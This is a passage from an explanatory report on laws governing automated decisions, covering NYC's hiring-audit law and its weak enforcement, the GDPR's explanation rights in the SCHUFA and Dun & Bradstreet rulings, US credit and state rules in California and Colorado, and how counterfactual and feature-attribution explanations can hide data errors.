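Apple could also enforce its rule immediately, because it controls the iPhone's software. Skiera's *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* contrasts this with privacy laws such as the EU's, which are generally enforced much later, if at all. The refusals cost smaller firms revenue, according to a study by Aridor, Che and colleagues described in University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs*. The French competition authority used the study's findings to rebut Apple's argument that the rule had not harmed advertisers.

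A refusal rate doesn't show whether every app obeyed the refusals. A developer might still try to recognise a phone by its model, settings and network address, and its owner would probably never notice. The lost revenue suggests that refusals stopped at least some tracking. Advertisers also adapted. According to the AppsFlyer figures in IT Brief UK, spending on iPhone app advertising grew 26% from 2023 to 2024, compared with 10% on Android phones, as marketers grew more confident that they could measure their campaigns without tracking people across apps.

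Someone who refuses to let a game track her can usually still play it, but a job applicant who refuses to let software assess him may have to give up his chance at the job.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has tried to protect job applicants by combining notice with published measurements. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out three main duties:

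1. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer must publish a summary of the results.
3. The employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. It must do so ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Suppose it advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. American employment lawyers often use a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a reason to look for discrimination. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, since a legitimate job requirement could also produce one.

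Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guide says the law requires no specific action regardless of the audit's results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144.

Under the law, employers must explain how to request an accommodation that other laws require, such as one for a disability, but they don't have to offer everyone else an alternative to the software. Most people who object to the software can only decline to apply. They can't easily tell whether another employer would treat them better, because no law makes employers publish how biased their human recruiters are.

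The law's definition of a covered tool leaves another gap. Software counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. Two employers could buy the same software and give the same applicant the same score, but only one might have to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

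### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for the required audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer, checking its website and its profiles on two job sites. After the researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

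| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers show why the figure of about 5% can't be read as a compliance rate. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, but it might also use no hiring software or have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. Some employers may have paid for an audit and kept it private, while others may have published one where the students couldn't find it. A missing notice might have gone to applicants by email, which the students would not have seen because they submitted no applications.

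The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law. Outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but applicants could not check.

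The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students were trained and had been told what to look for, so their difficulties are stronger evidence that the notices and audits were hard to find. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Of the documents they thought might be audit reports, only 31% were. None of the genuine reports had enough information to help someone decide whether to apply.

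Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, but the published results may not be typical. In a companion study, auditors said that in their experience many hiring tools, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One New York employer posted an audit with two ratios below 0.80 and later removed it, and the researchers could not establish why.

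An employer with a poor audit result has good reason to hide it. The city can fine it up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Publishing the result could give a rejected applicant or a federal agency evidence for a discrimination case that costs far more. The employer is also unlikely to be fined if outsiders can't tell whether it hid an audit or was never required to do one. Under such a law, stronger penalties for discrimination can make employers less willing to publish unless the penalty for hiding results rises too.

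The law also allows auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since ratios based on a few people can be misleading. Auditors used this exception to omit 20% of the ratios in the reports, mostly those for indigenous groups. As a result, applicants from those groups often had no figures for their own group, even when the employer had published an audit.

The researchers nonetheless see some value in the law because it makes employers stop and measure what their tools do. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. That change didn't require applicants to read anything. Whether it reduced discrimination depends on how fairly the company's human recruiters choose, and nobody has published data on that.

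### The audit of the city's enforcement

A regulator that can demand records could answer many questions that an applicant can't. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies.

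All of these companies had published an audit, and the city had taken their names from lists by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review could therefore find bad audits but not companies that had published nothing. The 17 problems are potential violations, since nobody had fully investigated them, but a few borderline cases can't explain such a large gap. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

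Complaints often failed to reach the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even callers who reached the department could have difficulty, because its guide asks complainants for the tool's name and type, and an applicant whose employer never sent a notice would be unlikely to know either.

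In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints. In reply to the Comptroller, the department maintained that there was no evidence of widespread violations. But it was unlikely to have much evidence either way, because it relied mainly on complaints, which applicants could seldom make and the helpline often lost.

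Accounts differ on whether the department had to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no proactive powers of investigation, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the department was allowed to enforce the law proactively and rarely did. The department's review of the 32 companies shows that it could at least check public documents without a complaint. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and more help from technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

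The city has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more staff and a research division, and that automated decisions are among his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. As of late November 2026, however, the city did not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144.

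Other states have drawn different lessons. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Illinois now requires notice and also bans AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to name the tool and describe the data it uses, but does not require a bias audit. Before the law passed, legislators removed a requirement that employers give people the core reasons for an unfavourable decision.

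## What must a person be told about an automated decision, and what may they then do?

European law gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, although lawyers argued for years about whether it did. In the United States, what people must be told and what they may then do depend on the state and the kind of decision. Connecticut's legislators decided against requiring such an explanation.

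### The European provisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 and 14 set out what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 sets out what it must tell them when they ask. All three require an organisation that makes automated decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them.

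Article 22 also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A bank can therefore let software refuse loans, but a refused applicant can insist that an employee get involved.

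Article 22 does not mention an explanation, but Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards that people should have. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers. Recitals are the numbered statements of purpose at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

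### Did a right to explanation exist?

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one decision, and between explaining before a decision and after it. Before a bank, for example, has made a decision, it can explain only how its system works. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the bank collects the data, so they can't require it to explain a particular decision. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests the future. Wachter and colleagues therefore concluded that it also requires only a general explanation of the system, even though people can use it after a decision.

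Wachter and colleagues also relied on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the recital, so they inferred that legislators had left it out on purpose. On this reading, the woman with the merged credit file could learn that the bank's software considers income, debts and payment history, but not which of these had counted against her. The researchers thought this was inadequate and suggested ways to strengthen the law.

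Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it, who is rarely an engineer, can understand it and use it, at least to exercise her other rights. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining its decisions. Suppose a bank's software gives 40 points for a steady job and 30 for a year without late payments, and approves anyone with 60. An applicant who knows these rules, and has a steady job and a recent late payment, can work out that she got 40 points and why. She couldn't do this from a general description of a model that combines hundreds of variables.

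Wachter and colleagues were right that the binding text of Article 22 contains no right to an explanation. But Selbst and Powles had the better argument about its purpose, since people can't do much with a right to contest a decision if they have to guess at the reasons for it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on what EU law means, could settle the matter. Before it did, it had to decide in another case who makes the decision when a bank relies on a score that someone else produced.

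### When a credit score counts as a decision

*SCHUFA Holding*, which the Court decided in December 2023, concerned a loan applicant in Germany. A lender had refused the loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

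If the Court had accepted this argument, Article 22 would have protected very few borrowers. Only the lender would have counted as making the decision, and it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then comply with Article 22 and answer questions about the logic of the score.

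The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition. A company that automates a serious decision without meeting one of the exceptions breaks the law even if nobody objects, so this protection doesn't depend on anyone reading a notice. The phrase "draws strongly" weakens the protection, because national courts have to judge from the facts how much a lender relied on a score. A lender that gives real weight to other information may fall outside Article 22, along with the agency that supplied the score.

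### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a mobile phone company that refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the ruling calls CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her finances as too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

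The firm had given CK information that included a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the firm had met its obligation, although the firm had sent her nothing new since the ruling. She took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the firm's account seemed to be false. The information given to CK showed very good credit standing, but the original refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

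The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm would have to hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The firm would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this.

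The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't use their rights to express a view and contest a decision unless they first understand the reasons. An adequate explanation has to meet these conditions:

1. It describes the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, as opposed to ones it might apply in general.
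2. It lets the person understand which of her personal data the company used, and how.
3. It is concise, easy to obtain and in plain language.

A company isn't excused from explaining an automated decision because its software is complicated. It also can't satisfy this duty by sending the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK only its formula, she probably still wouldn't have known which fact about her had mattered. The Court suggested that the firm could instead tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and whoever calculates it has to choose which change to report.

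The Vienna court had worried that a right to information would be useless if a company could send false information without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice dealt with only part of this problem. CK can check her personal data and see the credit profile that the firm sent to the phone company, and the firm has to explain why that profile differed from what it told her. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, so she has no general right to the material she would need to recalculate the score. She has to rely on the firm's explanation, even though its earlier account contradicted the refusal.

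### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

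A company therefore can't avoid scrutiny just by calling its method secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, describes this as a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. Under the new procedure, an authority can see the evidence on their behalf, but they depend on its skill and staffing. An authority with no one able to examine a scoring model might not recognise a false description of it.

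The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian federal court and the ruling in February 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the Court only interprets the law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so her case then returned to Vienna. The ruling did not require the phone company to offer her a contract.

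### Article 86 of the AI Act

People have weaker rights under Article 22 of the GDPR when an employee is genuinely involved in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, for example in employment, education or credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

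An employer therefore can't avoid this duty merely by having a manager make the final choice. But Article 86 gives the applicant only a right to an explanation, not a right to correct the data, obtain human review or have the decision reversed. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

Article 86 appears to apply already, though its starting date is easy to misread. In July 2026 the EU published the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but that the Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and education. Those sections contain most of the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the delayed parts.

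But the delayed sections also contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so an employer that receives a request under Article 86 before December 2027 could argue that its software doesn't yet legally count as high-risk. The applicant could answer that the Act already lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, and that legislators could have delayed Article 86 but didn't. The applicant's reading fits the published dates better, but a court might well accept the employer's. Complaining to a regulator may not help much either, because several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

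Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in the same package as the AI Omnibus. Today, a critic can argue that a bank doesn't need to automate a loan decision to make a contract, because an employee could decide instead. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the decision. Companies could then automate more decisions without consent, though people could still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The AI Omnibus did not include this amendment, so its adoption left Article 22 unchanged.

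### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that turns down an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. This "adverse-action notice" must either state the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The lender can't just write that the applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards. Lenders must follow these rules even if their software is hard to explain.

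Official commentary on the regulation says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Such a short list is easy to read, but it may leave out many of the factors a complex model used. An applicant given a reason such as "too many recent late payments" also doesn't learn how many would have been acceptable.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers errors in the underlying records. A lender that relied on a credit report must tell the applicant which agency supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute anything wrong in it. The agency must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

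These laws would serve the woman with the merged file fairly well. She would learn the reason for the refusal and the name of the agency, and could find the stranger's debts in her report. She could sue the lender if it gave no proper reasons, and the agency if it failed to investigate her complaint properly. But the lender would not have to reconsider her application once the agency had corrected the file, so she would have to apply again.

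The duty to give reasons applies to credit, but job applicants rejected by software have no equivalent federal right to be told why. This is one of the gaps that states have tried to fill.

### California's rules

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions, which both take effect on January 1, 2027. California's rules apply to lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue or the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households.

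Before a business uses the software, it must give notice of the data that affect the output, the role of any human in the decision, and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, a consumer can ask how the software processed her information, what output it produced, and how the business used that output.

The business must also offer either an opt-out, with another way to get a decision, or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An opt-out would help the job seeker who dislikes screening software but can't realistically withdraw his application. But California makes an exception for hiring. An employer need not offer either option if it uses the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer has the evidence on both points, so a rejected applicant would find it hard to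 show that the exception doesn't apply.

California's rules also cover only software that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This could encourage businesses to involve a competent human before they refuse anyone, which may be better for applicants than an appeal afterwards. But applicants can't see whether the employee analysed the output or just clicked "reject". As with New York City's hiring law, a business first judges for itself whether the rules apply.

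Colorado's law has a lower threshold. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision, even if a human makes the final choice. It also applies to nonprofits and to companies of any size. It adds insurance and essential government services to the areas covered, but exempts many insurers and healthcare organisations.

### What Colorado removed and what it kept

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect, after the governor complained of a "complex compliance regime" and businesses lobbied against it. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law removed the duties of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and required reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis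 Wright Tremaine.

The duties that disappeared would have made companies look for discrimination in their software whether or not anybody complained. Those that remain mostly help individuals after a bad result. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives a refused applicant the following:

1. Notice that the organisation uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough, for example a link near the application form.
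2. Within 30 days of the refusal, a plain description of the decision and of the software's role in it, with instructions for using her other rights.
3. On request, the name of the software, its version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied this information.
4. A way to obtain her data and correct factual errors.
5. Human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

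The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. A woman whose file was merged with a stranger's could have the stranger's debt removed, but she would have no right to demand a better score. Her score should improve if the company runs the software again with the corrected data, so the right to reconsideration matters a great deal to her.

Under the law, a human reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, and have enough information to understand what the software can and can't do. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. But a company can deny the review if it would not be commercially reasonable. The 2024 law instead required human review on appeal where it was technically feasible, unless an appeal would not serve the consumer's interests. An employer that rejects 20,000 applicants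 could feasibly hire people to review them all, but under the new law it might argue that this would cost too much.

The new statute also requires less explanation than the 2024 law, which made companies state the principal reasons for a refusal. Companies now have to describe only the decision and the software's role, which they might do by writing that an automated assessment contributed to the refusal. The attorney general's proposed rules would close much of this gap by requiring companies to disclose the principal reasons too (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). If the final rules keep that requirement, applicants will have a right to reasons, although a later attorney general could remove it more easily than if it were in the statute.

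Colorado also treats trade secrets differently from the EU. A company may withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer that it has withheld something. It doesn't have to show the information to a regulator or court first, so CK would have had less help under Colorado law than under EU law.

### The argument over Colorado's rules

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) records that his office filed a first draft on August 11 and invited comments until a hearing on October 26. The office issued a revised draft on October 6. By early December, it did not appear to have announced final rules.

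Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The revised draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker looked at that output, and the outcome agreed with it. A company can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that agreement doesn't prove influence, because a trained employee may reach the same conclusion on her own.

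That is true, but only the company can show what its employee considered. The applicant can see, at most, that the outcome matched the software's output. Outsiders had a similar problem under New York City's law. Colorado's presumption requires the company to produce evidence, and an employee who did review the file independently should have some.

Crenshaw also objects to requiring companies to name the sources of their data, including particular data brokers, and wants them to disclose only categories of sources. Companies would then not have to trace data through long chains of suppliers. But if a company says only that it used "consumer reporting agencies", a person with an error in one agency's file can't tell which agency holds it. Crenshaw's fallback is to name only the direct supplier. This would tell people where to begin, though they might have to trace an error back through several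 companies.

A third dispute is over whether people should see the score or ranking that the software gave them, as the draft would allow. Crenshaw warns that fraudsters could use scores to work out how a model operates, and that competitors could benefit too. The risk is plausible where people can submit many applications and watch how the score changes, but much smaller when a refused tenant learns one score.

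The proposed rules would also make human review more demanding. Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that under the August draft the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of the original decision-maker and not report to that person. The reviewer should also be able to work without help from the software. The draft lists factors for deciding when a review is commercially reasonable and presumes in favour of review for some adverse outcomes. Crenshaw considers the revised version of this rule stricter than the statute requires. EPIC, a privacy group, instead complains that companies could use several provisions across the rules to avoid responsibility.

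### One enforcer and a pending lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, SB 26-189. If a company never sends someone an explanation, that person can't sue under SB 26-189 but can still sue under older laws, such as those against discrimination. In discrimination cases, the new law divides liability between the software's developer and the company that used it, according to their share of the fault. It also voids contracts that would shift the cost of one party's discrimination to the other.

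Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before taking it to court, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This delay can still help the person concerned, because the company may fix the violation by sending her the missing explanation. But a company that expects a warning has less reason to comply before it gets one. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office also said in the cover letter to the revised draft that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

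Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the new law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's regulator was similarly short of resources and missed most of the potential problems that the state's auditors found. Colorado's attorney general has a larger office to draw on and stronger penalties. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists fines of up to $20,000, or up to $50,000 for repeated violations. But the law covers lenders, landlords, schools and employers across the state, and the added staff time isn't enough to investigate many of them.

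A lawsuit could delay enforcement further. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department later joined the case. The claims include that the law compelled speech, burdened commerce between states and was too vague (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). On April 27, the court suspended enforcement at the request of both sides.

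The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general can't act on violations that occur until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's next request for an injunction. xAI had until June 11 to make that request. If it did and the court hasn't ruled by January, companies will at first face no enforcement for violating the new law. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026), a case summary from June 1, describes the lawsuit as ongoing.

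According to the National Law Review (2026), many of xAI's claims are moot because the new law drops the duties to prevent discrimination that were central to the case. The claim about compelled speech may survive. The new law consists largely of disclosures that companies must make, so a court that objected to compelled disclosure could weaken most of what Colorado kept.

### The powers compared

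The laws give a refused applicant different combinations of rights. Under American credit law, she is entitled to specific reasons and can sue, but she has no right to have her application reviewed. California's rules may give her that review, but no right to sue under them. Some people in Colorado can also opt out of automated profiling under the state's separate privacy act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new law doesn't specify how the two laws interact.

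| Power | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit laws | California, from 2027 | Colorado SB 26-189, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | When the organisation obtains data | Not in this article | After a refusal | Before use | Before use |
| Reasons | Explanation on request | Explanation on request | Specific main reasons | How the software produced its output, on request | The software's role; main reasons under the draft rules |
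| Correction | Personal data | No | Credit reports | Under general privacy law | Factual data, not scores |
| Human review | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent | No | No | Appeal or opt-out, with exceptions | Where commercially reasonable |
| Opt-out | Ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions | No | No | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Not in this law |
| Private lawsuit | Yes | Not in this article | Yes, for some violations | No | No new right to sue |
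| Penalty | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Left to member states | Damages and regulators' penalties | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional (2025 rates) | Up to $20,000, or $50,000 for repeated violations |

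## Can an explanation reveal that a decision was wrong?

European law and American credit law both entitle a borrower to some explanation of why software refused her credit. Even an accurate explanation may give her no hint that the decision rested on a mistake. A lender can usually explain the same refusal accurately in several ways, some far more useful to her than others.

### Rules, ranked factors and counterfactuals

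The most direct way to explain an automated decision is to disclose the rule, such as a table of points and the total an applicant needs. This works only if the rule is short. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights, and a student who read them all would not know why her predicted grade was low.

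A bank with a complicated model can instead rank the factors that counted for or against an applicant, a method researchers call feature attribution. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, don't need access to the model's inner workings. They generate many cases by altering some of the applicant's details, run them through the model, and fit a simple formula to the results. The weights in the formula estimate how much each factor contributed to her score. These weights apply only to people much like her, so income might have a large weight for her and a small one for someone richer.

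A counterfactual explanation, the kind that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, names a change that would have altered the result. To find one, a program searches for the input x′ that is closest to the applicant's actual data x and whose score reaches the threshold t:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here f is the model's scoring formula, and d measures how far apart two sets of data are. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by the amount that factor typically varies between people, and adding the results. A €1,000 difference in income then adds little to the distance if applicants' incomes vary widely. A bank can produce counterfactuals this way without revealing how its model works, and customers can understand them without knowing statistics.

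Language models can also write out reasons for their own answers, but whether those reasons are reliable is a separate question.

### Three true explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank grants credit if

2I − 3D + 0.5Y ≥ 4

where I is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros, D is the number of defaults on her record, and Y is the number of years she has lived at her address. An applicant earns €30,000, has one recorded default and moved in a year ago. Her score is 6 − 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, half a point too low. Any of these changes would have secured approval:

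| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| €2,500 more income | 6.5 − 3 + 0.5 = 4 |
| One more year at the address | 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 |
| No default | 6 − 0 + 0.5 = 6.5 |

Suppose the default belongs to another woman with the same name. All three explanations are still true, because they describe how the software treats the data it has. But only the one about the default gives the applicant a reason to suspect an error. If the bank writes that she needs another €2,500 a year, she may well ask her employer for a raise. She won't learn that she would have passed easily on correct data.

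A program that looks for the closest counterfactual would probably not mention the default. Suppose incomes typically vary by €10,000 and time at an address by five years. The extra €2,500 of income is then a distance of 0.25 (2,500 ÷ 10,000), and the extra year at the address is a distance of 0.2 (1 ÷ 5). Most applicants have no defaults, so the typical variation in defaults, as Wachter and colleagues measure it, is zero. The formula can't divide by zero, so a programmer has to choose another number. If she chooses 1, removing the default is a distance of 1, and the bank tells the applicant to wait another year because that is the closest change.

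Ranked factors could help her more. SHAP divides up the gap between her score and the average score of a comparison group. The bank might compare her with a typical applicant who earns €35,000, has no defaults, has spent four years at one address and scores 9, which is 5.5 points more than she does. The default accounts for 3 of those points, the address for 1.5 and income for 1, so the default ranks first. But if the typical applicant has spent ten years at one address, the address accounts for 4.5 points and ranks first instead. An American lender that gave four main reasons would mention the default either way, but in a model with hundreds of factors, the default could drop off the list.

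Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for the applicant. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to concern that ratio. Huang and Grote think it would be easier to show applicants the data on file and ask whether it is right. They are surely correct about this kind of error, since an applicant who sees a default she never had can object to it without understanding the model.

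### Advice for next time, or grounds for a challenge

Telling the applicant to earn more or wait a year offers her what researchers call recourse, a way to meet the system's criteria when she next applies. Contestation means challenging whether the original decision was correct. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that scholars have confused explaining why a decision was made with enabling people to contest it.

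Huang and Grote point out that recourse assumes cooperation, with the applicant accepting the refusal as sound and trusting the bank's advice. In a challenge, the two sides have opposing interests, because an error could cost the bank money or damage its reputation. A challenge also requires different facts. "If you were three years younger, you would have got an interview" is useless as advice, but it is excellent evidence for a complaint about age discrimination. Because evidence of discrimination usually concerns things a person can't change, the same counterfactual will rarely also be good advice.

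Following the advice can also leave the error in place. The applicant who waits a year gets her credit, but the stranger's default remains on her file and may count against her with a landlord or another bank. She may also believe that the refusal was her fault.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence strong enough to overturn it, and think an explanation need only supply the first. Recognising even that evidence may take specialist knowledge. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. The prediction is reasonable for most vegans, who tend to get less iron. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation helps him only if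 he, or someone advising him, understands the connection between diet, iron and fatigue.

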